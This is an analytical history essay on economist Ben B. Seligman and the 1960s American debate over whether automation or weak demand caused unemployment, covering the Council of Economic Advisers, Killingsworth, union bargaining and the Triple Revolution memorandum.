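# Ben B. Seligman and the American debate on automation and unemployment in the 1960s

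## Two explanations of American unemployment, 1957–1964

Ben B. Seligman (1912–1970) was an American economist who worked for trade unions and later taught at the University of Massachusetts. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare listed him as director of education and research for the Retail Clerks International Association, a union of shop workers, in *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), its record of hearings on a proposed automation commission. In his book *Most Notorious Victory* (1966), he argued that automation was destroying jobs faster than the American economy replaced them. He was taking a side in a debate among economists and officials, under way since the late 1950s, over why so many Americans were out of work while the economy grew. The book belongs with two better-known documents: the "Triple Revolution" memorandum of March 1964, which Seligman signed, and the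 February 1966 report of a national commission that he had urged Congress to create.

Unemployment rose from one period of prosperity to the next. It averaged 3.1 percent of the labor force from early 1951 to late 1953, 4.3 percent from mid-1955 to late 1957, 5.3 percent in the first half of 1960, and 5.6 percent through 1962 and most of 1963. By October 1963 the rate had been 5 percent or more for 71 consecutive months. Gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the economy produced in a year, stood at $556.8 billion in the third quarter of 1962. By the same quarter of 1963 it had reached $588.5 billion, but the unemployment rate had not changed.

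When productivity, or output per hour of work, rises, the same output takes fewer hours. Howard Bowen, chairman of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, wrote in his introduction to its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), that productivity in the private economy had grown by about 3 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the previous 35 years. The labor force was growing by 1.5 percent a year in the late 1950s. If hours per worker stayed the same, output had to grow by roughly 4.5 percent a year to hold the unemployment rate steady. GNP rose 5.7 percent between the two quarters above, but prices were rising by a little over 1 percent a year, so real growth was somewhere above 4 percent, about enough to keep the unemployment rate where it was. Economists disagreed about whether more spending could make output grow faster,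 and whether the unemployed would be hired if it did.

Automation here means production in which machines control and correct their own operation, so that fewer workers are needed to run them. A worker who loses his job to such a machine is displaced, whatever happens to total employment. He may find another job within a week. If he remains unemployed, there are two possible reasons. Structural unemployment persists because the unemployed lack the skills for the available jobs, live too far from them or are the wrong age. An example is a coal miner in Harlan County, Kentucky, whose mine has mechanized and who lives far from any vacancy he could fill. Demand-deficiency unemployment occurs because total spending is too low to employ everyone who wants work. An example is an assembly worker whose plant has dropped a shift because cars are not selling. He has the right skills and lives in the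 right place, and he returns to work when sales recover.

Automation can cause either kind of unemployment. It makes some skills obsolete, and it raises the amount the economy could produce, so spending has to grow faster to keep everyone at work. The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's economic staff, therefore refused to treat "technological unemployment" as a third category.

### The Council's case for more spending

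The argument had begun by 1961 and did not follow party lines. Arthur Burns, who had chaired the Council under President Eisenhower, thought most unemployment was cyclical and expected a good recovery to bring the rate down to 4 percent within 15 to 18 months, as Time's *State of Business* reported. Walter Heller, President Kennedy's chairman, agreed about the cause but thought the government would have to stimulate the economy. William McChesney Martin of the Federal Reserve Board disagreed with both and saw new structural forces at work. Time's *The Economy* reported a warning from the structural side that "massive monetary and fiscal stimulation" would set off inflation, and the Council's reply that the real problem was "inadequate demand".

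Heller's Council defined its goal as 4 percent unemployment. According to Herren, in *The Council of Economic Advisers' View of the Full-Employment Unemployment Rate*, it chose the figure in 1962 with a Phillips curve in mind, in which inflation rises as unemployment falls. The Council called 4 percent an interim target and hoped that training programs would later permit a lower one. The target also had a precedent in 1955, 1956 and 1957, when unemployment was below 4.5 percent. In *An Answer to Arthur F. Burns*, the Council used the same standard to calculate that the 6.4 percent rate at the end of 1960 left 2.4 percent of the labor force, or 1.7 million people, out of work beyond what full employment would allow.

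To turn that excess into dollars, the Council relied on a rule of thumb from Arthur Okun, a Yale economist who, like Robert Solow of MIT, advised it as a consultant. Okun had found that in the postwar years each extra point of unemployment above 4 percent went with a loss of about 3 percent of output. The encyclopedia article *Okun's Law* gives the formula:

P = A [1 + 0.03 (U − 4)]

Here A is actual output, U is the unemployment rate in percent, and P is potential output, which is what the economy would produce at 4 percent unemployment. In the third quarter of 1963, A was $588.5 billion and U was about 5.6, or 1.6 points above 4 percent. Multiplying 1.6 by 3 percent gives 4.8 percent, and 4.8 percent of $588.5 billion is a little over $28 billion. The Council also estimated potential output by drawing a trend line that rose 3.5 percent a year from actual output in mid-1955. It settled on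 a gap between actual and potential output of about $30 billion in both 1962 and 1963.

Okun (1973), who by then had qualified the three-for-one ratio but still largely stood by it, explained why output should rise by nearly 5 percent when 1.6 percent of the labor force goes back to work. People who had not been looking for work take jobs when jobs appear. Part-time workers get full weeks and others get overtime. Firms use the workers and machines they already have more fully, so output per hour goes up. This is also why the Council could count 1.1 million excess unemployed in 1963 and still expect an extra $30 billion of output to create 2 to 3 million jobs.

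The rule somewhat weakens a favorite structuralist argument. The Council expected real output to grow by about 15 percent between early 1961 and early 1964 and unemployment to fall by little more than a point, which critics could cite as proof that growth no longer created jobs. But potential output would grow by about 11 percent over the same three years, so only the remaining 4 percent or so would narrow the gap. Under the rule, unemployment would fall by a third of that, or about 1.3 points.

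Heller proposed to close the gap by cutting taxes. He blamed the income tax rates that Congress had set to pay for war and restrain inflation. They were still high enough to produce a large budget surplus at full employment, so they reduced spending during each recovery before the economy reached that point, an effect economists called "fiscal drag". On 28 October 1963 he described to a Senate subcommittee the effects of an $11.1 billion cut. Households would gain about $8.8 billion directly and roughly $1 billion more in dividends, since corporations would also pay less tax. Consumers had consistently spent about 93 percent of their after-tax income, so they would spend roughly $9 billion of this gain. That money would become other people's wages and profits, and they would spend most of it in turn. Heller put the total at twice the first round, or $18 billion. Higher sales would also lead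 businesses, home builders and local governments to invest another $5 to $7 billion, which would double in the same way to between $10 and $14 billion. The two parts come to roughly $30 billion.

The consumer part of this estimate relied on one of the steadiest ratios in American statistics. The Council admitted that the investment part, which made up more than a third of the total, was much less certain.

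### Killingsworth's case for a shift in the demand for labor

Charles Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University, put the structural case to the Senate in the same series of hearings. *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth 1979) restates his claim that the postwar economy had "twisted" the demand for labor. He argued that farm employment had collapsed while education, health care and research had expanded, and that these shifts, together with new technology, led employers to want fewer workers with little schooling and more with a great deal. He did not deny that spending was too low, and he granted some validity to the argument about fiscal drag.

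The labor force had partly adjusted. It had fewer poorly educated workers and more highly educated ones than before, and most people who left the farms had found other work. But Killingsworth argued that the adjustment was falling further behind, because unemployment had been rising among less-educated workers while falling among the better educated. If weak demand had been the only problem, one would expect both rates to have risen.

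From this he concluded that a tax cut would run into a shortage of educated workers. If households spent more and firms tried to expand, the firms would need not only machine operators and laborers but also engineers, technicians and supervisors, nearly all of whom already had jobs; in 1962 the unemployment rate for male college graduates was 1.4 percent. Firms would bid against one another for the few available, pushing up wages and prices. Production would stall for lack of people in key posts, and the less-educated would stay unemployed because the jobs that would have employed them never opened. On this view the tax cut was the wrong use of the money. Killingsworth noted that when the Council was asking for a tax cut that eventually came to $13 billion, the appropriation under the main federal training act was about $130 million, a hundredth as much. Seligman, writing in Commentary in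 1964, likewise doubted that an extra $30 billion of demand could do much for displaced miners and auto workers.

The Council first addressed the timing. It accepted that demand for highly educated workers had probably risen faster than supply over the postwar period. But the economy had operated near 4 percent unemployment in 1955–57 without serious skill shortages, so only a shift since then could prevent a return to that rate. The Council found that since 1957 unemployment among men with eight years of schooling or less had risen by about half, roughly in line with the overall rate, while the rate for college graduates had risen from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. These figures are evidence against a recent twist, though less than they might seem to be, because a rate that starts at 0.6 percent can more than double without many graduates being out of work. Unemployment figures also leave out men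 who have stopped looking for work. The Council attributed most of the decline in the number of less-educated men in the labor force to those aged 65 and over, but it later added that about half of the fall in their participation had come after 1957.

The Council's second answer, which it considered the central point, was that employers who cannot find skilled people train some or reorganize the work. When engineers become scarce and expensive, for example, a firm stops using them as draftsmen and trains draftsmen instead. Many firms had also kept underused skilled staff through the slack years, so they could expand for a while without hiring more. The Council also pointed to Western Europe. During the 1950s, output per manufacturing worker had risen two and a half times as fast in Germany as in the United States, and three times as fast in France, yet in 1960 unemployment was 1.0 percent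 in Germany and 1.9 percent in France. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that rapid technical change by itself keeps unemployment from falling to a low level.

Killingsworth thought the Council's argument assumed too much about labor markets. He cited economists who had studied how people find work and concluded that workers know little about openings elsewhere and seldom move. They also reported that employers almost never redesign jobs in peacetime to suit the available workers. The Council could answer that war production had once required such redesign and that unemployment had then fallen to 1.2 percent, but this did not show that employers would do the same in peacetime.

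### Telling the two causes apart

Weak demand also produces high unemployment among the unskilled, so that unemployment alone does not show which explanation is right. When the overall rate rose by one point, the rate typically rose by about two points for teenagers and nonwhite workers, about two and a half for unskilled workers, and only a quarter of a point for professionals. These movements reversed in recoveries. In Wheeling, West Virginia, the kind of place people had in mind when they spoke of structural decline, unemployment rose 6.9 points in the recession of 1960–61 and fell 7.8 points the following year.

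So the Council asked whether the vulnerable groups were doing worse than expected given the general slump. It took the relation between each group's unemployment rate and the overall rate in 1948–57, used it to calculate how much each group's rate should have risen by 1962, and compared the result with the actual change.

| Group | Actual rise, 1957–62 (points) | Expected rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
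| All goods-producing industries | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Durable goods manufacturing | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Construction | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Mining, forestry and fisheries | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| All blue-collar occupations | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Semi-skilled operatives | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Unskilled laborers | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Most of the rises were smaller than expected, including the one in durable goods manufacturing, the first place to look for the effects of automation. The exceptions, miners and unskilled laborers, are a problem for the Council because they are exactly the workers the structuralists were worried about.

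Killingsworth objected that the test, which went back to a 1961 congressional staff study by Edward Kalachek, refuted a theory nobody held. The study attributed to the structuralists the belief that structural change had surged in mid-1957 while demand stayed adequate, but Killingsworth believed the shift had been gradual since the war. He has a point, because if the twist was already at work in 1948–57, the "expected" figures may already include some of it, and the comparison can detect only a change in its pace. But the test was reasonable for the Council's purpose, which was to show that structural unemployment had not grown enough since 1957 to prevent a return to that year's 4 percent unemployment rate, not that it was small.

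Job vacancies would have been a better guide, because low spending should leave few jobs unfilled, whereas a growing structural mismatch should increase unfilled jobs and unemployment together. The United States had no proper count of vacancies. The closest substitute was an index of help-wanted advertisements in one newspaper in each of 33 labor-market areas. Adjusted for labor force growth, the index was well below its 1955–57 level in both 1960 and 1962. Even after the Council adjusted it for slack demand, it had not risen significantly. The Council conceded that newspaper advertisements were a crude measure, but the results favored its side.

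### What each side expected from the tax cut

Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964, when unemployment was 5.4 percent. Heller's Council had predicted that unemployment could fall to 4 percent over two or three years, even without improvements in training or placement. It expected unemployment to fall most among teenagers, Black workers and the unskilled, with no general shortage of skilled labor along the way. But it expected the rates for those groups to remain unacceptably high. In 1957, when the overall rate was just over 4 percent, 10.8 percent of teenagers and 9.4 percent of unskilled manual workers had been unemployed. The Council wanted training and regional programs for these groups. It added that spending would have to grow even faster if productivity growth sped up.

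Killingsworth also expected that more spending would create jobs, but he doubted that many more of them would go to less-skilled workers than to highly skilled ones. He argued that if the government relied too heavily on raising demand, employers would run short of qualified workers and inflation would set in before unemployment fell to 4 percent.

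## Seligman's case that automation was destroying jobs

Seligman took up automation fairly late, through union work. He had been an analyst at the wartime Office of Price Administration and an economist for the Council of Jewish Federations, and had written for magazines for years without addressing the subject. Stabile (2008), in *Automation, workers and union decline*, traces his research on it to 1956, when the United Auto Workers hired him. In April 1957 Seligman sent Victor Reuther, a senior union official, a seven-page memorandum that opened with Ford's engine plant in Cleveland. Automatic tools there carried out more than 500 boring, drilling and milling operations without human help. On one part of the line, 25 men did the work of 117. On another operation, five workers at two machines had made 38 rocker arm supports an hour. After automation, one worker made 750, about a hundred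 times as many per person.

Figures like these show what a machine could do at one station, but they are a poor guide to the whole economy. Output per hour across the economy was rising by about 3 percent a year, a rate at which a hundredfold gain takes more than 150 years.

Later in 1957 Seligman moved to the Retail Clerks, where he stayed for eight years. By July 1960 he had written a 27-page report on automation in shops. New cash registers had already cut the time to serve a customer by a third, and he described a future checkout that would scan groceries without a cashier. At the time he thought unions and employers could manage the change together. One of his models was the 1959 contract at Armour, the meat packer. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, describes its $500,000 "Automation Fund", which came with a joint committee to study displacement and try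 out remedies. Seligman also wanted a shorter working week at the same pay. But he grew more doubtful about bargaining, and by 1963 he was asking Congress to act.

### The job arithmetic

In June 1964 Commentary published Seligman's article "Automation and the State". He cited the familiar rise in productivity growth, from 2 percent a year before 1947 to about 3 percent after it, and added that the rate for 1960 to 1963 was 3.6 percent. With some 60 million people in the private labor force, he wrote, the economy had to create 2.1 million jobs a year just to keep unemployment from rising, and 1.5 million more for young people starting work. He gave nearly the same calculation in a statement that the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare printed that summer.

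The figure of 2.1 million is the number of workers whose labor employers would save if they produced only as much as before, not a count of jobs lost. When output per hour rises by 3.6 percent, last year's output takes about 3.5 percent fewer hours, and 3.5 percent of 60 million is 2.1 million. If output also rises by 3.6 percent, employers still need 60 million people, although some of them will have had to change jobs.

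So the calculation is really about how fast output has to grow. An extra 1.5 million jobs is 2.5 percent of 60 million. If hours per worker stay the same, the growth needed to employ everyone is:

(1.036 × 1.025) − 1 = 0.062, or 6.2 percent a year

The table repeats the calculation for each of Seligman's productivity rates. The last column uses the labor force's growth rate in the late 1950s, 1.5 percent a year, instead of his figure of 1.5 million entrants.

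| Productivity growth (percent a year) | Labor saved at constant output (millions of jobs) | Output growth needed, Seligman's entrants (percent) | Output growth needed, labor force growing 1.5 percent (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 3.0 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 3.6 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |

Seligman's figure for entrants is probably too high for this purpose. Some of the young people would replace workers who retired, and some would go to work for governments, outside the 60 million. He did not say whether he had allowed for either. But the number of teenagers looking for work was rising, so the late-1950s rate may be too low. The 3.6 percent is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, because it covers only three years, most of them a recovery from the recession of 1960–61, and output per hour usually rises quickly in a recovery.

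The two versions of the text have an important difference in how they describe economic growth. In Commentary, Seligman wrote that gross national product had grown by as much as 6 percent a year, yet no new jobs had appeared for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. In the Senate statement, the 6 percent is "in current dollars", and so includes inflation. With prices rising by a little over 1 percent a year, that is a little under 5 percent in real terms.

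This matters because only real output takes labor to produce. Real growth of 6 percent, sustained for several years, would have roughly matched the 6.2 percent that Seligman's figures require. The continued unemployment of miners and packinghouse workers would then have been good evidence that growth could not help them. But if real growth was a little under 5 percent, unemployment should have risen from slow growth alone, by his arithmetic. The magazine version therefore makes the structural case look stronger than his numbers justify.

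Seligman also cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that advancing technology had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. The government's 1964 Manpower Report showed that nonfarm employment had risen by 4.3 million between 1957 and 1963, but Seligman examined where those jobs had come from. Governments had hired 46 percent of the new workers directly, and government purchasing accounted for another 19 percent. Nonprofit institutions supplied 16 percent and part-time private jobs 14 percent. The remaining 5 percent, or about 215,000 jobs in six years, were full-time jobs that private industry had created on its own.

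Seligman concluded from this breakdown that private industry had failed to meet the challenge of automation. But a defender of the Council's demand argument could have used the same table, because government hiring and purchasing, which had produced about 2.8 million jobs, are part of total spending.

Seligman was sometimes less careful with larger numbers. *From the Vaults* reprints the opening of his early 1965 article in the magazine Dissent, where he cited a Labor Department forecast that manufacturing would lose 200,000 jobs a year to technology. He then repeated an estimate by "private observers" that computers were eliminating up to 40,000 jobs a week, and calculated that the work force would disappear by 1999. Forty thousand jobs a week is 2.1 million a year, the same as the labor saved at constant output. Whoever first produced the weekly figure had probably counted saved labor as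 lost jobs. Seligman presented the figure as other people's pessimism, but he did not point out the mistake.

### Slow growth and the wrong skills

Seligman argued that output was growing too slowly to offset rising productivity, a problem that more spending could in principle solve. He also argued that displaced workers could not fill the new jobs, however many there were, which called for a different policy because more spending would not help.

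Seligman admitted in *Commentary* that "some unemployment may be attributed to lagging effective demand" and that it was almost impossible to separate the causes statistically. He doubted that the tax cut would help because he expected the new spending to go to industries other than the ones shedding workers. Those were mature industries such as steel, cars, clothing and food processing, and he did not expect their sales to grow fast enough to bring the old jobs back. A laid-off packinghouse worker could not simply move into a government office.

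The claims are compatible, because an economy can grow too slowly and also have workers whom employers would not want at any likely rate of growth. But Seligman's arithmetic supports only the claim about growth, and it weakens his evidence for the claim about skills, because weak demand also keeps the unskilled out of work. A miner's failure to find a job in those years therefore does not show that he would fail in a tighter labor market. To show that, Seligman needed evidence from several years in which output grew as fast as his calculation required, and he offered none.

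Seligman's direct evidence on skills was thin. He mentioned several hundred printing-trade vacancies that nobody was available to fill in Washington, which had no program to train printers. He also noted that two-thirds of young people entering the labor force had no specific training. These facts suggest a shortage of training, but they don't support his much stronger claim that most of the unemployed could not fill the available jobs even after ten years of training.

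### Costs outside the company accounts

Seligman left the Retail Clerks for the University of Massachusetts in 1965, which gave him time to write *Most notorious victory* (Seligman, 1966), a 441-page book on the history, psychology, politics and economics of automation. Robert Heilbroner, an economist who also expected machines to make human labor redundant, wrote the foreword. Akst (2013), in *Automation Anxiety*, considers Seligman the gloomier of the two and points to chapter titles such as "Work Without Men" and "The Trauma We Await". The Review of Politics ran a notice of the book in 1967, titled *Man Vs. Computer*. Herbert Simon, a social scientist who had also written a book on automation, listed Seligman among the "criers of alarm" in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*.

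According to Stabile, the first three chapters run from ancient times to the assembly line. In them, Seligman argued that the automatic factory was an old ambition and that businessmen had wanted machines partly to free themselves from dependence on skilled craftsmen. The fourth chapter describes how far automation had advanced in industry. Oil refining was easy to automate because it already ran largely as a continuous flow. Seligman was impressed that computers now let manufacturers make separate objects in the same way.

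In his Senate statement, Seligman described a 120-foot, computer-controlled line at a Western Electric plant that made 1,200 resistors an hour. The only human work was some watching and taking the package off the end. He also said that a machine tool that followed instructions on punched tape could replace as many as six ordinary machines and their operators, and that almost 4,000 of these tools were in use by 1963. Engineers' jobs were at risk too, he argued, since a computer could solve in 30 minutes a design problem that took a man with a slide rule six days.

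Seligman accepted that the new methods raised output and lowered costs, but he objected that a company's accounts record the wages it saves and leave out what happens to the workers it lays off. The displaced worker loses income, his town loses customers, and the government may have to support him. Since the company bears little of this cost, it does not affect the decision to buy the machine. Seligman told the senators that social costs would have to rise faster than productive capacity before they slowed the spread of automation, and that by then the turmoil might be close to unbearable. He therefore wanted government to study the consequences in advance.

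Seligman was right that company accounts leave out some of the costs of automation, but he did not estimate those costs. The accounts also leave out some of the benefits, such as lower prices for customers, so the omission of costs cannot show that automation did more harm than good. The uncounted costs are still a reason for those who gain from automation to compensate those who lose.

The sixth chapter, as Stabile summarizes it, covers both workers who lost their jobs and those who kept them. Displaced factory workers often had to take lower-paid service jobs or leave town, and Seligman criticized economists who talked as if labor moved to the highest bidder like any other commodity. He argued that automation increased the alienation of the workers who stayed, meaning that they lost control over their work and any sense that it had a purpose. He took the idea of alienation largely from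 Marx's early writings. The sociologist Robert Blauner had concluded that automation reduced alienation, and the management writer Peter Drucker expected it to bring more skilled jobs. Seligman answered with studies of automated offices. One found that the staff were more ill-tempered and more often sick, and another found that relations at work had come to resemble those on a factory floor.

Two studies of offices are weak evidence against Blauner, especially about automation's effect on factory workers. Seligman's 1960 report for the Retail Clerks had quoted a store executive who said that automatic retailing took the fun out of the job, which is suggestive but only one man's opinion. In the eleventh chapter he relied on a more general argument, that a craftsman shapes his material and can take pride in the result, while a worker who serves an automatic process only reacts to it. In a magazine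 essay published the same year as the book, Seligman (1966) wrote of a "new breed of utopians", engineers and systems men who wanted reliability above all and found human beings unreliable.

Stabile notes that Seligman treated alienation as an effect of technology, whereas Marx traced it to workers' lack of control over the means of production. If the machine itself is the cause, neither a change of ownership nor a better contract will help.

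### Why bargaining protected only the workers inside

The seventh chapter opens with George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions, telling its 1963 convention that automation was "a curse to society". Seligman thought many union officials were in a panic, and doubted that their contracts could do much about the problem. A union bargains for people who hold jobs at the plant, and can win them severance pay, early retirement or a transfer. But the contract does nothing for a man who lost his job two years earlier, or for a school-leaver the plant would once have hired.

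Seligman's harshest example was coal. John L. Lewis, the leader of the United Mine Workers, let the mine owners mechanize in return for good wages. Lewis said he would rather have half a million men working for decent pay than a million in poverty. Several hundred thousand miners lost their jobs, and Seligman remarked that Lewis gained a reputation as a "labor statesman". Lewis may have been right that the industry could not support a million men at good wages, but the raises depended on other miners losing their jobs.

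In 1960 Harry Bridges of the West Coast longshoremen's union signed an agreement that let employers bring in containers and cargo-handling machinery without restriction, according to FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*. In exchange, Time's *The Automation Jobless* reported, the union got a guarantee of present jobs, early retirement and generous death benefits. Seligman looked at the workers the guarantee didn't cover. The union divided dockworkers into "A" men, who had regular work and benefits, and "B" men, whom employers called when they needed extra hands. The "B" men, most of them Black, were the ones displaced, and the work they did get was usually the worst available.

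Arrangements of this kind also hid some of the job losses. The New York Review of Books described "silent firing", in which a company lays nobody off but stops hiring. A count of layoffs would miss these losses, which would fall on young people who never got a first job. They would appear in the statistics, if at all, as unemployed teenagers.

Automation also weakened the strike, which works by stopping production. When the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers struck a Gulf Oil refinery, supervisors kept the automated plant running by themselves. The union won a promise of 60 days' notice before layoffs. In meat packing, the large companies closed their big-city plants and opened smaller ones in towns where they could pay less and avoid the union. In other industries, unions fought one another for the remaining jobs. The airline pilots, for example, tried to replace the flight engineer in the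 cockpit with a pilot.

Seligman concluded that bargaining could only "take care of those who are inside the plant". Others had reached the same conclusion by then, including the labor writer Paul Jacobs, whom Glaberman quoted in 1965. The cases support this conclusion well, but they are weaker support for the claim that jobs were disappearing across the economy, because they do not show how many of the men who left the mines and the docks found other work.

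### Remedies

Seligman thought government would have to help workers outside the plant if unions could not. His fullest list of proposals, in the Commentary article, began with better ways of matching people to jobs. The country had about 1,900 public employment offices, but they handled only around 15 percent of new hires. He wanted employers to register their vacancies, perhaps in return for an adjustment in their unemployment insurance rates, and to give warning of mass layoffs. Studebaker had given one week's notice in December 1963 when it closed its factory in South Bend, Indiana, and put 7,000 people out of work. He also wanted government to help people move. Sweden paid travel costs and allowances to redundant workers who went where employers needed them, and it financed construction in towns with high unemployment. Seligman credited these measures with keeping Swedish unemployment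 down to 1.5 percent, although he did not consider how much of the low rate was due to strong demand.

Seligman was less hopeful about retraining. Labor Department officials said that 88 percent of those who completed courses under the federal training act of 1962 had found jobs. Seligman replied that of 65,000 people who enrolled, only 27,500 had received training in 1963, and only 17,000 of those had been able to use it. That is 62 percent, and he did not explain why it differed from the official rate. At either rate, the program was tiny compared with the 400,000 workers Congress hoped to retrain in three years. He also noted that administrators wanted good results and so chose the applicants most likely to succeed. A high placement rate among these trainees is weak evidence of what training could do for other unemployed people. People over 45 made up more than a quarter of the unemployed,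 but only 10 percent of the training programs involved them.

Public works had a larger place in his plans. He proposed building roads, schools, housing, parks and urban transport, which he expected to employ several million people with little education and teach them some basic skills. Of all his remedies, this one best fits both halves of his diagnosis, because it would raise total spending, as the Council wanted, and direct the money to work that displaced laborers could do. It also shows that he objected to a tax cut that left consumers and companies to decide whom the new spending would employ, rather than to demand policy as such.

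That still left at least a million people, by his estimate and not counting the aged, who were unlikely ever to work again. Seligman proposed giving them enough money to live decently. In March 1964 he had signed the Ad Hoc Committee's *The Triple Revolution*, but in this article, three months later, he suggested payments only for this group. By 1966 he had gone further. Stabile reports that in the eighth chapter of the book he judged a guaranteed annual income the best plan available to government and cited the free-market economist Milton Friedman's negative income tax, under which the government would make payments to households whose income fell below a set level. The proposal fits poorly with the eleventh chapter, where he calls work the most important human activity and the standard for judging a man's worth. A guaranteed income would keep a displaced miner out of poverty, but by that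 standard he would still have lost a great deal.

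## The Triple Revolution memorandum and how far Seligman shared its view

In 1964 Seligman signed "The Triple Revolution", a memorandum whose central proposal was the guaranteed income he favored by 1966. It originated with W. H. Ferry, a vice-president of the Fund for the Republic, whose Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions was in Santa Barbara, California. Ferry drew heavily on the ideas of Robert Theobald, a consulting economist. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent the memorandum to President Johnson on 22 March 1964, with copies to the leaders of Congress and the secretary of labor.

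Twenty-six people signed the covering letter, and the version the Ad Hoc Committee printed ends with 34 names. Among them were the chemist Linus Pauling; Michael Harrington, who had written *The Other America*; the student activists Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin; and James Boggs, a Detroit auto worker. Seligman listed his title at the Retail Clerks. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal added that he agreed broadly but not entirely.

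The three revolutions were cybernation, which joined computers to self-regulating machines; nuclear weapons, which could destroy civilization but not win wars; and the worldwide demand for human rights. Most of the memorandum is about cybernation.

Lee White, a counsel to the president, answered Ferry on 6 April. He listed what Johnson had already done, including the war on poverty and a request that Congress set up a commission on technological change, and promised "thoughtful consideration". The covering letter had predicted that measures like these would fall short. The press paid more attention to the memorandum, which more than 500 newspapers and magazines discussed over the following year, according to Modern Age.

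### Why the committee wanted to separate income from jobs

The committee argued that cybernated machines could turn out goods almost without limit and would need less and less human labor. But most people get their income from a job, and those who lose their jobs live on unemployment insurance or relief and buy little beyond necessities. Firms then produce less, so other workers lose their jobs and also buy less. The committee concluded that paying people only through jobs had become the main brake on production, and that everyone should have an income whether or not they worked.

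Heller's Council would have recognized the claim in the middle of this argument, that lost spending destroys jobs, because the case for the tax cut was that new spending would create them. The committee therefore had to show that new spending could no longer create enough jobs, and its evidence for this was weak.

*The Triple Revolution* estimated that GNP had to grow by $30 billion a year just to keep unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. GNP was already growing at the first rate. Johnson (1964), in *Annual Message to the Congress*, reported that it had grown by $30 billion in 1963, to more than $600 billion, while unemployment averaged 5.7 percent. The additional $40 to $60 billion is well above the Council's gap of about $30 billion. By Okun's rule, an extra $40 billion would lower unemployment from 5.5 percent to about 3.3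 percent, and $60 billion would lower it to about 2.2 percent. The committee did not define an acceptable level. It may have had a stricter standard than the Council's 4 percent, or it may have expected each billion dollars to create fewer jobs. Either way, a large shortfall in spending does not prove that more spending could not close it.

The committee also thought the official rate greatly understated unemployment, because the government counted only people who had recently looked for a job. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official number, but did not explain how it arrived at that figure. The objection was sound, and Johnson himself told Congress that some older workers gave up searching and dropped out of the count. But his figures showed that the labor force as a whole grew by 1.1 million in 1963, nearly a third more than in an average year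 of the previous five, with the largest increases among young people and married women.

The memorandum's claim that a permanently depressed class was developing had less support. The poorest fifth of the population received 4.9 percent of total income in 1944 and 4.7 percent in 1963. These figures suggest that the poor were not catching up, but the committee dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation to 1960, so cybernation cannot explain why their share was already low in 1944.

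The committee thought military and space spending was hiding the problem. This spending made up about 10 percent of GNP and directly employed 6 to 8 million people, and Johnson had begun to cut it. Seligman shared this worry. In 1964 he reminded the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare that his earlier statement had dealt partly with converting defense and space plants to other uses, a problem he thought strikingly similar to automation.

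### The proposals

The committee asked government to guarantee every person and family "an adequate income as a matter of right", but did not name an amount. The guarantee would replace unemployment insurance, relief and other welfare payments.

Because the change would take time, the committee added a program for the transition. It wanted to train an extra 100,000 teachers a year, build 700,000 to 1 million low-cost homes a year, develop rapid transit, and set up a public power system using coal from distressed areas. It also wanted a tax system that redistributed income, and unions that organized the unemployed and bargained for them. It proposed spending $2 billion or more a year on public works. It estimated that each billion would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs, so $2 billion would employ at most a tenth of the official unemployed. The committee acknowledged that it would be deceptive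 to present public investment as likely to produce full employment.

The committee proposed democratically controlled planning agencies at every level of government. These agencies would collect data on the effects of cybernation, find ways to encourage it, and help people move into other useful occupations. The committee also wanted government to use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation to limit hardship. Encouraging cybernation and regulating its speed are compatible if government speeds up automation in general but delays it where workers have no other work to move into. The committee did not say how officials would decide which machines to delay.

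In a footnote, Theobald and Boggs dissented from the transitional program. They expected machines to take any new conventional jobs, and people to turn to new forms of "work" and leisure. They thought the program suited the old economy of scarcity better than the coming economy of abundance.

Seligman did not join them. That alone is weak evidence of his opinion, but three months later, in *Automation and the State*, published in *Commentary*, he proposed his own works program, which he expected to employ several million people. He gave no cost estimate, but at the committee's rate, 3 million jobs would cost $15 to $20 billion a year, more than the whole tax cut. He evidently had more faith than Theobald or Boggs that government could still find work for people with little education.

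### The 5 percent statistic

Seligman and the memorandum both used the statistic that private industry's own efforts had produced only about 5 percent of 4.3 million new jobs. Seligman credited it to a table in the 1964 Manpower Report, which Johnson sent to Congress 13 days before the memorandum's date. The committee gave no source, but the matching total and share suggest that it used the same table.

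The committee dated the 4.3 million jobs to 1957–62, while Seligman dated them to 1957–63. These are unlikely to both be right, since employment rose by almost a million in 1963 alone. Seligman's dates are probably correct, because he named the table and gave the Senate the same years.

The committee also wrote that well over half of the new jobs were in the public sector, mostly in teaching. By Seligman's breakdown, governments had directly hired only 46 percent of the new workers. To get well over half, the committee must have added the 19 percent whose jobs came from government purchasing, many of whom would have worked for private companies with government contracts.

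The 5 percent figure excludes private jobs that depended on government orders and about 600,000 part-time private jobs, some of which may have suited the people who took them. It is also a net figure, so it can be small even when firms hire many people. If one firm hires 1,000 people and another lays off 950, the total rises by only 50. The figure also covers years in which unemployment rose from a little over 4 percent to more than 5.5 percent, when weak demand would have held back private hiring with or without automation.

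The committee predicted from this statistic that, if cybernation spread through services as many expected, the private sector would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years. Seligman drew a milder conclusion for the Senate but was more careless in *Commentary*. Right after the breakdown, he added a sentence that is not in the Senate statement, saying that 200,000 jobs were therefore lost each year. This does not follow from a table of jobs added. He may have been rounding up the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate for manufacturing, which comes to about 170,000 jobs a year.

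### Work, leisure and income

The committee welcomed the end of much paid work. It argued that society no longer needed to impose repetitive toil and that people could spend their time on teaching, learning and other activities that earned no profit. This seems to be the opposite of Seligman's view that work is the measure of a person's worth.

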